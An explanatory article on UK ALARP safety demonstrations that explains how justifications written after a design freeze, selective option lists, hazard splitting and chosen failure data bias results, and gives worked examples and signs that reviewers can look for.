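# ALARP justifications written after the design has been chosen

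## What an ALARP demonstration is and when it should be written

"As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is the standard of risk control in British health and safety law. Whoever creates a risk to workers or the public must take every measure that would reduce it, except those whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk they would remove. In industries where a single accident can kill many people, such as nuclear power or offshore oil and gas, companies must also argue in writing that they have met the standard, in what engineers call an ALARP demonstration. Companies should write it while they are choosing a design, but some write it only afterwards, when it is unlikely to change anything.

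### The legal test

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and walls of an underground roadway in a coal mine. Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has a defence only by showing that the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of safety at work, quotes both judges in its guidance for inspectors and remarks that the courts have said little else about what "reasonably practicable" means.

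Parliament made the idea general in 1974 with the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act. Britain had until then spent 150 years accumulating separate laws for particular industries and even particular regions, according to *Risk Assessment in the UK Health and Safety System* (Russ, 2010). In 1970 the government set up a committee under Lord Robens, which recommended a single framework and a single national authority. The Act requires employers to protect their employees, and other people whom their work puts at risk, "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). HSE treats SFAIRP and ALARP as calling for the same tests, though lawyers in court must use the statute's wording.

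The person or organisation with this duty is called the dutyholder. Dutyholders decide for themselves how to control their risks and then justify the decision to the regulator. Russ gives a practical reason for this arrangement, which is that HSE cannot be expert in the operation of every technology and workplace. The drawback is that dutyholders have a stake in the outcome of the arguments they write.

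The law places the burden of proof on the dutyholder. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, an explanation for new staff, starts from the presumption that the dutyholder will adopt a safety measure unless it can show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company adopts a measure only if the benefits exceed the costs, but under ALARP it may still have to pay when the costs are higher. HSE gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not.

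Nobody has fixed a number between those extremes. HSE has published no formula, and holds only that the disproportion must always be gross and that the ratio can rise with the risk. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, an October 2025 guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), repeats older figures that John Locke, a former director general of HSE, gave at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. He suggested that costs might reach three times the benefits where workers bear the risk. For the public, he suggested a factor of about two at low risk and around ten at higher risk. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note for inspectors of major-hazard sites that HSE has since withdrawn, gave a similar scale, from one or two for the smallest risks to at least ten for the largest.

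The rules on cost are firmer. A dutyholder may count the cost of installing, running and maintaining a measure, and any production lost because of it, but must subtract whatever the measure saves. It may not argue that it cannot afford the measure, because HSE disregards the company's size and finances.

The gross disproportion test is disputed. A judge in *Baker v Quantum* called gross disproportion an "unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*. In 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation proposed replacing the test with a broader judgement of what is proportionate. Ministers replied in March 2026, in the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation*, that they would define the term in legislation for the nuclear industry and hoped to finish by the end of the year. HSE announced in June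 2025 that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001 to 2003. These disputes are about how much a dutyholder must spend and do not affect the order in which it should decide and argue.

### Three bands of risk

Regulators also sort risks by size. The scheme goes back to HSE's work on the tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations, and HSE later observed that regulators were increasingly applying the approach to other major industrial hazards, though not always with the same limits. It has three bands:

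- **Unacceptable.** The risk is too high even for people used to dangerous work, such as miners or offshore fishermen.
- **Tolerable if ALARP.** Society will live with the risk for the sake of some benefit, but, as HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* makes explicit, only when the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.
- **Broadly acceptable.** The risk is comparable to those of everyday life, such as crossing the road or taking a train.

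ONR's inspectors use the bands to decide where to spend their time, and ONR warns against reading them as the legal test. The legal duty applies at every level of risk. A dutyholder may have done everything reasonably practicable and still be left with an unacceptable risk, in which case ONR can expect it to stop operating. A risk may also be broadly acceptable before the dutyholder has shown that it is ALARP. A calculation that puts a plant comfortably inside the tolerable band is therefore not an ALARP demonstration, because it gives the size of the risk without showing whether the company could have reduced it.

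### What the dutyholder has to write

In high-hazard industries, the ALARP demonstration is usually part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For example, the operator of a nuclear site must produce an adequate safety case as a condition of its licence, and ONR expects it to include the ALARP argument. No law requires a separate ALARP document.

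ONR summarises the argument as two questions: what more could the dutyholder do to reduce the risk, and why should it not do so? For familiar hazards the answer is often short, because the dutyholder can point to relevant good practice, which means controls that the regulator already recognises as meeting the law. For new technology, or a large plant with many interacting systems, good practice is only the starting point, and the dutyholder has to compare risk with sacrifice for each measure. It may support its case with a cost-benefit calculation, but ONR does not accept one on its own.

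### Searching from the safest option down

HSE attaches particular importance to design because that is when there is most scope to remove a hazard altogether. It defines the design stage as beginning with concept selection, the early decision that fixes the basic type and layout of an installation. HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable in design*, last updated in 2003, sets out a procedure for choosing between options. The dutyholder lists the practicable options and starts with the safest. It must adopt that option unless it can show that doing so is not reasonably practicable, in which case it considers the next safest in the same way. ONR also tells its inspectors to look for a comparison of options that begins with the safest.

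In an invented example, a company planning a chemical plant has three practicable layouts. Layout A uses a solvent that cannot burn. Layout B uses a flammable solvent but puts the control room several hundred metres from the process. Layout C uses the flammable solvent and puts the control room next to the process, behind a reinforced wall. C is the cheapest, and other firms have built plants like it, so the company measures A and B against C.

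| Layout | Extra cost over C | Worker deaths expected over the plant's life | Cost per death averted, compared with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £30 million | 0.05 | about £67 million |
| B | £1 million | 0.10 | £2.5 million |
| C | none | 0.50 | none |

The engineers consider A first. If they value preventing a death at £1 million, roughly the figure in HSE's withdrawn note, A costs about 67 times its benefit. That is far above any factor Locke mentioned, so they can reject A and record why. They then consider B, which averts 0.4 of an expected death for £1 million. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject B too, because its benefit is worth only £400,000. But the ratio of 2.5 is within the factor of three that Locke suggested for workers, so by that standard the company must build B. The engineers stop there and do not consider C, although it is the cheapest layout and has precedents,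 because HSE cannot accept a less protective option merely for being much cheaper.

By this point the demonstration is more or less written, because the company produced its list of options and its reason for rejecting A while making the choice. It only needs to keep them.

The ratios are less certain than the table suggests. HSE acknowledged in a note, now withdrawn, that estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Dividing the frequencies in the example by ten raises B's ratio to 25, which would justify refusing it, while multiplying them by ten lowers the ratio to 0.25, making B's cost a quarter of its benefit. An engineer who does not yet know which layout will be chosen has no particular reason to favour a high or a low estimate.

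If the company instead picks C because it is cheap, signs the contracts, and then hires an analyst to write the ALARP demonstration, the analyst can produce a document with the same headings and much the same table. But the analyst knows before starting the analysis that they have to reject B.

HSE does allow one kind of prior commitment. If a business could not achieve its essential purpose without a particular design, HSE could not reject the design outright, and the dutyholder would have to make that design as safe as reasonably practicable. HSE expects such cases to be rare, since most businesses can achieve theirs in several ways.

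### Post hoc justification

A post hoc justification is an ALARP demonstration written after the design decision to support that decision. A document qualifies only if both its timing and its purpose fit this definition. Safety specialists have long known of this fault. Russ, who worked at HSE's research laboratory, lists 19 common failings in risk assessment, drawing on a review the laboratory made in 2002. The first on the list is using an assessment to justify a decision already taken.

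If the date were the only test, late justifications would include the safety case for an old system that never had one, which is a different kind of document. An operator may have run a plant or flown an aircraft for decades before anyone required a written case, and by then it is too late to choose another design. But whoever writes the case can still look for hazards that earlier engineers missed and ask what would be worth changing, and the operator may then make those changes. ONR expects operators of older facilities to compare them with modern standards in this way. HSE accepts that more risk may remain than in a new plant, because fitting a measure to existing equipment often costs more than designing it in. Retrospective cases can still be badly flawed. The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had one before an in-flight fire killed all 14 people aboard a Nimrod in 2006. According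 to Russ, nobody properly assessed the risks when engineers designed modifications to the aircraft, and those who prepared the later safety case did not properly collect and review the maintenance data.

Reverse ALARP is another fault, which Russ lists separately. The dutyholder argues that it may remove an existing safety measure, or leave it unrepaired, because restoring it costs too much. A post hoc justification, by contrast, defends a design that never included the measure.

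### The position of AI developers

ALARP is not a general legal duty on frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, but workplace law does apply to businesses that use AI. Minutes of a January 2026 board meeting record HSE's view that dutyholders must identify and manage the risks in their workplaces, including those from AI (HSE, 2026). Frontier developers write risk reports on their own models, which assess the catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. These reports make a claim comparable to that of a safety case, that the remaining risk is acceptable given the safeguards. In an ALARP demonstration, the dutyholder must also explain why it has not reduced a tolerable risk further, whereas a developer can call a risk acceptable without naming any measure that it considered and rejected.

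## How a fixed design decides the answer before the analysis starts

The analyst hired to defend layout C at the invented chemical plant could do the job honestly and still reach the answer the company wants. Once the layout has been chosen, changing it would mean new drawings, broken contracts and a later opening, all of which count as sacrifice. If the total is large enough, it looks grossly disproportionate to the risk reduction from almost any improvement.

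### Why the analysis comes late

A quantitative risk analysis (QRA) calculates how often accidents are expected and how many people they would harm. For a process plant, the analyst needs to know what each vessel holds, at what pressure, and how close people will be to it. Designers settle these details as they go along. Stephens and Round (2017), in *Integrating ALARP and Inherent Safety into Fast-Track Design*, report from experience of engineering contractors that the ALARP demonstration therefore usually comes towards the end of a project. Researchers have reported late analyses in the Norwegian offshore industry too. Company procedures can delay the demonstration further. Engineers who mistakenly believe that ALARP matters only for risks in the middle, tolerable band have to wait for the QRA to identify those risks, although the legal duty applies in every band.

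As the design team makes choices, inherently safer options are among the first to be ruled out. Inherently safer design means removing a hazard, or making it much smaller, through features inseparable from the plant, such as a solvent that cannot burn. An engineer can add an alarm to a finished design, but changing the solvent may mean changing the vessels, the pipework and the layout. Stephens and Round call this "substantial unpicking of the design".

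They give the example of a plant that captures waste heat from its generators and needs a fluid to carry it. The candidates include steam, pressurised water and synthetic oils, which differ in pressure, toxicity and flammability. The usual risk assessment requires a detailed process design, which the engineers cannot produce until they have chosen the fluid. The eventual assessment may omit the fluid's hazards entirely, because the risk of fire and explosion elsewhere in the plant is much greater.

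HSE accepts that engineers may have little information for evaluating risks when they choose between early options. It tells inspectors to judge those choices by whatever good practice exists and by general design principles, such as eliminating a hazard rather than controlling it. Engineers can apply these criteria without a QRA, since they do not need an accident frequency to know that a non-flammable solvent is safer than a flammable one. Lacking the data for an early QRA therefore does not excuse a company for leaving the whole ALARP argument until the QRA is done. NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore safety regulator, runs a scheme under which operators notify it of a proposed design early enough for it to comment, because many early decisions become "extremely difficult to change" after construction.

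### The arithmetic of lock-in

The gross disproportion test can be put as a rule with the date in it. A company must adopt a measure while

C + L(t) ≤ D × V × Δr × T

The left side is the cost of adopting the measure at time t. C is what the measure would have cost at the concept stage, and L(t) is the extra cost of rework and delay. The right side is the most the company can be required to pay. Δr is the expected number of deaths the measure prevents each year, T is the number of years the plant will run, V is the value of preventing one death, and D is the disproportion factor, the multiple of the benefit above which a cost counts as grossly disproportionate.

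In an illustrative case, a measure avoids 0.002 expected deaths a year at a plant that will run for 25 years, or 0.05 deaths in total. If V is £2 million, the benefit is worth £100,000, and if D is 6, the cost ceiling is £600,000. The measure costs £400,000 at the concept stage, so the company must adopt it. After the design freeze, when the company allows changes only by formal exception, rework and delay add £5 million to that cost.

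| Stage (illustrative) | Rework and delay, L | Total cost | Cost divided by benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | none | £400,000 | 4 | adopt |
| Early detailed design | £150,000 | £550,000 | 5.5 | adopt |
| Late detailed design | £300,000 | £700,000 | 7 | reject |
| After the freeze | £5 million | £5.4 million | 54 | reject |

The verdict changes once L exceeds £200,000, even though the rows differ only in how far the drawings have progressed. The risk and the protection the measure would give are the same in every row.

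HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* contains a calculation of the same form as the right side of the rule. In HSE's example, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340, and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in any year. Eliminating the explosion over a 25-year plant life is worth about £9,300 at 2003 values. HSE thinks a disproportion factor above ten is unlikely even for an accident of this size, so the ceiling on spending to eliminate it is about £93,000. HSE offers the calculation only as a coarse way of screening measures. Still, a short delay to a large project could cost more than £93,000, which would be enough to rule out a measure against a disaster this rare.

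Neither HSE's example nor the rule includes discounting. Applying HSE's 2003 discount rate for future safety benefits, 1.5% a year, would lower the ceiling in the illustrative case from £600,000 to about £500,000. The measure would still pass at the concept stage, though with less room for delay.

Uncertainty about the inputs matters more. HSE warns that some of them may be out by a factor of three or more. Unless the dutyholder has already used the extreme value, HSE does not find it compelling when a cost exceeds the limit by less than that factor. With a factor of three, the illustrative measure would have to cost more than £1.8 million before the company had a compelling reason to refuse it, which means an L above £1.4 million. If L is between £200,000 and £1.4 million, the cost exceeds the limit, but not by enough to give the company a compelling reason to refuse. An L of £5 million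 is well above that range, but if the accident frequency had been underestimated by a factor of ten, the limit would rise to £6 million and the company would have to adopt the measure even after the freeze.

### New and existing plant

Once a plant is running, T is the number of years it has left, so the ceiling falls as the plant ages. In the illustrative case it falls by £24,000 a year. After a little over eight years it is below £400,000, and the measure fails even if it costs no more to fit than it would have at the start.

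HSE accepts limited remaining life and the higher cost of retrofitting as reasons to require less risk reduction at an existing plant. It also accepts that installing a safety measure can put people at risk, and the dutyholder must weigh that risk against the later benefit.

ONR is wary of the argument that a plant has too little life left to justify an upgrade. It may accept the argument if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically no more than ten years away. Otherwise, an operator could use the argument to refuse an upgrade and then extend the plant's life. ONR also expects the risk to stay below the level it regards as unacceptable, and expects operators who cannot fully meet a modern standard to look for ways to meet part of it.

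HSE holds new plant to a higher standard than existing plant, expecting a new installation to carry no more risk than the best existing practice for comparable functions. A design that has been frozen but not built still counts as new plant under this standard, although the cost of changing it has begun to approach that of changing an existing plant.

HSE also sets different starting points for comparing costs. For an existing plant, the dutyholder compares each option with the present situation. For an installation under construction, HSE tells the dutyholder to start from an option already known to be reasonably practicable, such as one that represents good practice. HSE's reason is that nobody can separate the cost of safety measures from the cost of building the installation. It does not mention companies that left their analysis too late, though the rule can be read more broadly as stopping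 a company from using its own frozen drawings as the baseline, which would take L out of the calculation.

The owner of an old plant usually has a better excuse. *Living with legacy risk*, a preprint by Ale, Hartford and Slater on dams, sea defences and similar structures, discusses dangers that come to light long after construction. Engineers may have understood the technology poorly when they built the structure, or the surroundings may have changed since. The preprint treats decisions that were misguided even at the time as exceptions. It nevertheless calls ALARP a convenient approach to such risks, because ALARP offers the escape that "what is done is done". The rule above has the same weakness, because L is the same whether or not the company could have foreseen the problem, and whether or not it looked.

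The same difficulty can arise under fixed legal limits. The Netherlands sets a maximum individual risk of one in a million a year for industrial installations. When gas extraction in Groningen began to cause earthquakes, meeting that limit would have meant demolishing existing houses and building new ones. According to Ale and colleagues, the government considered this too intrusive and expensive, and instead applied the limit for floods, which is ten times higher. The existing houses affected which risk was considered acceptable, much as L does in an ALARP calculation. However, the Dutch government had to choose a different limit openly, while a company can include L in its calculation as one more cost.

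### Whether a company may count a cost it created

There is a reasonable case for counting L. HSE lets a dutyholder count the costs that are necessary and sufficient to implement a measure, and ORR, Britain's rail regulator, also counts necessary costs. Once the design is frozen, rework is a necessary cost. If the company could not count L, it might have to spend £5.4 million for a benefit worth £100,000, when it could probably prevent more harm by spending the money on something else.

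Counting the extra cost of changing a fixed design rewards delay. For example, two companies might have identical plants. One looks for safer options at the concept stage, finds a measure and pays £400,000 for it. The other waits until after the design freeze, finds the same measure and pays nothing, because the measure would now cost enough for the company to prove gross disproportion.

HSE's rules on what counts as a cost can reduce L. Under its checklist, an operator cannot count oil or gas left in the field during work on a platform as lost production, because the operator can still sell it later. The operator may count only the interest on the postponed income, plus some operating costs. Suppose £3 million of the £5 million in the example is income that arrives six months late. At 3.5% a year, the interest is about £50,000, so L drops to a little over £2 million before operating costs.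 The measure still fails by a wide margin. Such rules remove exaggerated costs, but most of the remaining £2 million could be genuine.

In this guidance, HSE does not address whether a dutyholder may rely on costs caused by its own lateness. The answer may depend on the date at which a court applies the test. According to Notify Technology, a software vendor, the court in *Baker v Quantum* held in 2011 that what is "safe" depends on general knowledge and standards at the time of the alleged breach. That protects a company from being judged by what people learned later, but it could also count against a company that ignored a known option. L was zero if the breach took place when the company chose its design, but already large if it took place when the plant opened.

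Australian rail law is more explicit about time. The national rail safety regulator's guideline, *Meaning of duty to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable* (ONRSR, 2021), reproduces the statutory definition of "reasonably practicable", which covers what "is, or was at a particular time" reasonably able to be done. This wording leaves room to ask what a railway could have done before it fixed a design, but it does not settle how to treat the cost of correcting the design.

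Courts can also punish delay with a larger fine. The law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn describes a council that first assessed the risks of a busway in 2016, several years after it opened and a year after someone had died. The council then appealed against enforcement action instead of dealing with the risks, and more people died. According to the firm, the fine reflected how long the failures had lasted as well as the harm. Setting a fine for delay is separate from deciding whether a late measure is reasonably practicable.

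Regulators can avoid the problem by intervening before the cost of rework grows. Where the law requires a safety case at the design stage, HSE may reject the safety case or prevent further work. Elsewhere, HSE tells inspectors that they may have no formal power to halt a design and should try to persuade the company by pointing to enforcement problems it may face once the plant is in use. A company has little reason to fear that warning if it expects HSE to accept the cost of rework as a defence later.

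### Pricing each option at the date it was discarded

One remedy is to use what each option would have cost on the day the company discarded it. In the illustrative case, the company would compare £400,000 with the £600,000 ceiling no matter when it wrote the demonstration. It would have to conclude that it should have adopted the measure, and it would gain nothing by waiting.

To apply this fairly, the company must also consider what it knew at the time. ONRSR asks what a dutyholder knew, or ought reasonably to have known, about a risk and the ways of reducing it. If nobody could have known of a hazard until after the freeze, the company's carelessness did not create the extra cost, and the company has a good claim to count that cost. An option the team never considered is harder to deal with because nobody discarded it on a particular date. The nearest substitute is the date by which a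 competent team would have thought of it.

The remedy also needs records, which often don't exist. Stephens and Round describe projects on which safety staff had to search unrelated design documents for relevant decisions and then fit ALARP arguments to them. HSE notes that companies have no explicit general duty to record the options they considered, but it finds it hard to see how they could show that their risks are ALARP without mentioning the options they rejected. In Australia, ONRSR reads the law as requiring railways to document why they selected or rejected each control. Without such a record, somebody has to work out after the design freeze what an option would have cost before it, when the company already knows which figure would suit it.

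A further objection is that the company cannot decide what to do today from an old price. Even if it was wrong to reject the measure at £400,000, spending £5.4 million now may not be the best way to protect people. It would be better to do two calculations, one at the historical price to judge the original choice and one at the present price to help decide what to change now. A regulator could then hold the company responsible for the first decision without insisting on a wasteful repair.

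The present calculation must also cover smaller measures. Suppose a retrofit would achieve a third of the original risk reduction and cost £150,000, including all rework. Its cost ceiling is £200,000, so the company must fit it, even though it does not have to fit the full measure. An analyst who priced only the full measure would miss this obligation.

Used this way, historical pricing is a sound check on the design choice. It cannot recover the safety the company lost by choosing badly, and it depends on honest estimates from people who may have reasons to defend the original decision.

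### Commitment to earlier choices

Stephens and Round observe that even when a project could still revisit a decision, the design team may have become committed to it and may resist any suggestion that it was wrong. They write as practitioners and did not measure how often this happens or how strong the resistance is.

Psychologists call the wider tendency to put more into a failing course of action because you chose it "escalation of commitment". Barry Staw tested it in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) by asking business students to play an executive dividing research money between a company's divisions. Some students chose which division would receive the first round of funding, while others learned that somebody else had chosen. Staw then told them how the division had performed and asked them to allocate a second round. Students gave the division the most money when they had chosen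 it themselves and it had performed badly.

Staw's study parallels the design case but is only indirect evidence about it. His students handled imaginary money in a short exercise and did not have to decide whether a plant was safe. Real design teams also have a sound reason to resist late changes, because rework costs money. When engineers defend a frozen design, it is therefore hard for an outsider to tell whether they are committed to their earlier choice or have correctly calculated that a change is not worth the cost.

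A team that cites money already spent as a reason to keep a design is defending its past decision. If the company has paid £3 million for drawings, that money is gone whichever design it builds, so it does not belong in the ALARP calculation. The only costs that count are those of new drawings and other future work.

Commitment to a design can also affect the estimate of L. The engineers who know most about the cost of changing a design are often those who produced it. ONR tells inspectors to check that dutyholders do not inflate costs, and HSE rules out "gold plating", which means pricing a more elaborate version of a measure than safety requires. These checks work best against obvious exaggeration. In the illustrative case, the company would have to adopt the measure if it estimated rework at £150,000 but could refuse if it estimated £250,000, and an inspector might have trouble showing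 that either figure was unreasonable.

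## How options and numbers are fitted to the conclusion, and the signs they leave

An analyst can defend a fixed design with more than the cost of rework. The analyst also decides which alternatives to list, how to divide up the hazards, where to find failure data and how large a disproportion counts as gross. These choices need judgement even in an honest demonstration, so an analyst can steer the result without writing anything false.

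Regulators have long known about the problem. HSE's *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment*, published in 2003, presents examples of good work alongside mistakes HSE had met, and includes 26 case studies. HSE's laboratory compiled it after reviewing published critiques of risk assessment and how HSE's divisions evaluate the assessments they receive. One of the pitfalls it lists is carrying out an assessment to justify a decision already made, which is also first on Russ's list. Inspectors can rarely observe that motive directly, so they have to look for signs of it in the options and the numbers.

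### Alternatives that could not win

An ALARP demonstration compares the chosen design with others, so the result depends on which others the team lists. Menon, Bloomfield and Clement, in *Interpreting ALARP*, offer an informal mathematical definition that makes this plain. With the signs rearranged, it says that a design with risk R and cost C is ALARP unless there is another design with a lower risk R′ and a cost C′ such that

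C′ < C, or (R − R′) / (C′ − C) > f

Here f is the smallest risk reduction per extra pound that still obliges the company to spend the money. With a disproportion factor of six and a value of £2 million for each death prevented, f is one death per £12 million. A team can apply the test only to the designs it has thought of, and Menon and colleagues note that these may not include an ALARP design.

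At the invented chemical plant, an analyst defending layout C could leave out layout B, which had the distant control room, and list two other options. One puts the control room in another town, at a cost of £40 million. The other uses a more toxic solvent and costs more than C. The analyst can truthfully reject both. A reviewer should ask whether the company might ever have built any of the rejected options. If each was either impossible or worse than the chosen design on both cost and safety, the chosen design was bound to win the comparison.

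Such a list can have an innocent explanation. The team may have rejected the serious rivals at concept selection and recorded them in another document, or the industry may have settled on one design long ago. But operators usually have further options. In guidance on chemical sites that it has since withdrawn, HSE expected an operator to have nothing further it could do, short of shutting the plant, in only a minority of cases. It also commissioned a database of risk-reduction measures to help its assessors judge whether an operator could do more.

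A good alternative can also lose because of the order in which the company considers the options. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) covers the case of a cheap, simple measure and a more expensive one that would reduce the risk further. The more expensive measure may be reasonably practicable on its own but not after the company has installed the cheap one, because less risk is left to remove.

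For example, suppose the better measure costs £800,000 and prevents harm worth £300,000, while the simpler one costs £200,000 and prevents £180,000 of the same harm. With a factor of six, the company must adopt the better measure, because it costs less than £1.8 million, six times the value of the harm it prevents. The better measure also passes in a direct comparison with the simpler one, because it costs £600,000 more and prevents another £120,000 of harm, a ratio of five. But if the company has already fitted the simpler measure, it would have to spend the full £800,000 to prevent that extra £120,000 of harm, which raises the ratio to 6.7 and allows the company to refuse.

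HSE tells inspectors that dutyholders should evaluate every option, or combination of options, against the same baseline. A reviewer can therefore check whether the company added a small improvement to the baseline shortly before assessing a larger one. If so, the company may simply have acted quickly on a cheap idea, which is usually good.

### One measure divided among five hazards

Most plants have many hazards, and a single measure may act on several of them. If the analyst compares the full cost of the measure with its benefit for one hazard at a time, the measure can look like poor value in every comparison.

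In an invented example, a remotely operated shut-off valve would cost £500,000. It would limit the size of a leak, which would reduce the risk from five kinds of accident. The value of preventing a death is again £2 million and the disproportion factor is six.

| Hazard | Deaths prevented over the plant's life | Benefit | £500,000 divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | 0.020 | £40,000 | 12.5 |
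| Jet fire | 0.012 | £24,000 | 20.8 |
| Toxic cloud | 0.008 | £16,000 | 31.3 |
| Pool fire | 0.006 | £12,000 | 41.7 |
| Fire spreading to the next unit | 0.004 | £8,000 | 62.5 |
| All five together | 0.050 | £100,000 | 5 |

An analyst who goes through the table row by row rejects the valve five times, each time by a factor of at least two. But the company buys the valve only once and gets all five benefits. The true ratio is five, so the company must install it.

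Finer divisions make the distortion worse. If a measure's true ratio of cost to benefit is r and the analyst divides its benefit equally among n hazards, the ratio for each hazard is n × r. The valve's ratio is five and the limit is six, so dividing its benefit equally between two hazards would have been enough to reject it.

An engineer can in good faith miss part of a measure's benefit by assessing it against one accident at a time. HSE's withdrawn guidance required all necessary measures to be in place for each major accident. It also described a method some operators used, in which they picked representative accidents and looked for further measures against the most frequent. Someone who follows that method carefully may never add up the benefit of one valve across all the accidents. The sign of this mistake is the same measure, at the same price, in several lists of rejected options.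 A reviewer can find it by sorting the rejected measures by name instead of by hazard.

Dividing up the hazards can also make the risk look smaller than it is. Oil & Gas UK gives an upper limit of a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for a worker's total risk. Ten hazards that each carry a 1 in 5,000 chance look tolerable one by one, but together they carry a chance of about 1 in 500. Miller (2018), in *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*, makes the same objection to risk matrices, the grids of likelihood and severity that many companies use to plot hazards. A matrix deals with one risk at a time, so it cannot show whether a person's total risk is tolerable.

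The withdrawn guidance gave companies a further reason to prefer small hazards. Where a risk was broadly acceptable and the operator followed good practice, HSE assumed a disproportion factor of zero, so the operator did not have to add further measures, though it was still expected to consider obvious and cheap ones. An analyst who wrongly compared each hazard separately with the risk bands might classify them all as broadly acceptable.

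A company can get a similar effect by dividing the work among more people. If one technician does a job that carries a 1 in 500 chance of death a year, the risk is twice the limit for workers. If four technicians share the job equally, each has a 1 in 2,000 chance and is inside the limit, but the expected number of deaths has not changed. There may be good reasons to share the job, such as reducing fatigue. A reviewer can see the total risk by asking for the potential loss of life, the average number of deaths expected each year among everyone exposed.

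### Why hazard-by-hazard claims do not add up

The valve example is one case of a more general mistake. Menon and colleagues analysed safety arguments from several industries and found a common pattern, in which the company claims that the whole system is ALARP because each hazard is. They write the assumption semi-formally as

ALARP(X + Y + Z) = ALARP(X) + ALARP(Y) + ALARP(Z)

The arguments they examined typically did not justify this assumption. It is false when hazards share the cost of a measure, as with the valve. Their own example is static analysis, which uses software to check a program's code without running it. The tools may cost too much for one system but be worth buying for several.

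The assumption also fails when the company has missed a hazard, or when a single fault can cause several failures at once. A measure against one hazard may make another worse. On a submarine, for instance, reducing the risk of fire may increase the risk of drowning.

Several hazards can also require the same protection at the same time. Suppose a plant relies on one operator to respond to three alarms, and the argument for each alarm depends on the operator answering within a minute. Each argument may be sound on its own, but if a power failure sets off all three alarms together, the operator cannot give each one the attention it requires.

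Buyers of complex military systems often ask the supplier of each part for a separate ALARP claim, which can increase the overall risk. Menon and colleagues give the example of a system with one team responsible for training and another for operations. Realistic training exposes trainees to more danger but makes later operations safer. If the training team has to minimise its own risk, it may hold exercises only in daylight, leaving crews less prepared for real operations at night. Both teams could then report that they had reduced their own risks as far as practicable, even though people were in more danger overall.

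Analysts have to break a refinery or a warship into parts, so a hazard-by-hazard layout is not suspicious in itself. A reviewer should check whether someone then considered the measures, people and equipment that several hazards share. If no one was responsible for that step, the cause is probably how the company or its customer divided the work. It is harder to excuse a company that did it for some measures and left out the expensive ones.

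### Failure data and assumptions

A risk calculation requires equipment failure rates. Few plants have had enough serious failures for analysts to calculate these rates from the plant's own records, so analysts use averages from industry databases. Oil & Gas UK accepts this generic data during design, or as a starting point for a plant already in use. For ageing equipment with known defects or too few inspections, it wants the analyst to use information about the actual equipment or acknowledge the uncertainty.

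An average failure frequency can badly understate a hazard that only a few plants have. Miller uses the example of brittle fracture, in which metal cracks suddenly, often in the cold. If only 1% of installations are vulnerable to it, a database that spreads their failures over all installations gives the vulnerable ones a frequency 100 times too low. It also gives the other 99% a risk they do not have.

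He also objects that small leaks from worn seals and loose fittings dominate the databases, while most major accidents have other causes, such as errors in isolating equipment for maintenance. Analysts fit a curve to the many small leaks and use it to estimate the rare large ones.

An analyst who wants a low failure rate for a worn plant can cite a respected database and leave out the inspection reports. A sign of this is a calculation that would be the same if the plant were new. A lack of local data could be an innocent explanation, unless the maintenance department has corrosion measurements on file.

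Analysts can reach very different results even when nobody has asked them for a particular answer. Miller describes an exercise, reported in 2002, in which the Danish research institute Risø gave six consultancies the same information about a chemical installation and asked them to assess it. The organisers shared every question and answer among them. For three of the 11 systems, their estimates differed by a factor of more than 10,000. Estimates of one risk ranged from intolerable to broadly acceptable. When the consultancies aligned their assumptions as far as they could, the differences fell to a factor of about 100, except for one system, where it remained 10,000.

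An analyst who knows the required answer can choose inputs that favour it while keeping each one defensible. If a calculation multiplies five uncertain inputs, halving each one divides the result by 32. Some inputs have little evidence behind them. According to Miller, risk models typically assume without explanation that fire-fighting systems are 50% effective.

Miller concludes that companies should stop using QRA for ALARP decisions and write reasoned arguments instead. He is a consultant who made that change himself, and his claim that it succeeded every time rests on his own experience. The Risø results support his view that a single risk figure deserves little trust. They do not show that a written argument is harder to fit to a chosen conclusion, and an analyst can select favourable reasons as easily as favourable data.

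Results that fall just inside a limit deserve attention for the same reason. A calculated risk to workers of 0.95 in 1,000 a year is 5% below the limit, a margin far smaller than the uncertainty in most such calculations. Oil & Gas UK requires the margin to be significantly larger than the uncertainty, and expects analysts to test whether realistic changes to the inputs would alter the result. A close result does not necessarily mean that anyone adjusted the figures, since engineers often improve a design until it meets a limit and then stop, which is a mistake under ALARP.

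### Costs, benefits and the disproportion factor

An analyst can make a measure look like poor value by overstating its cost or leaving out part of its benefit. HSE and ONR warn inspectors about inflated prices, and HSE commissioned a database of typical costs that assessors can use for comparison. Missing benefits are easier to overlook because nothing in the document looks wrong. HSE notes that, as well as saving lives, a measure may spare the company clean-up costs, higher insurance premiums and damage to its own assets. If the shut-off valve also avoids £150,000 of expected damage to the plant, its net cost falls to £350,000 and its ratio falls from 5 to 3.5.

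The value of preventing a death can also be out of date. HSE's withdrawn guidance gives about £1.65 million, at 2008 values. An analyst who still uses that figure is comparing equipment costs at today's prices with a value of life at 2008 prices. The cause may simply be an old spreadsheet, and a reviewer can correct the figure in a minute.

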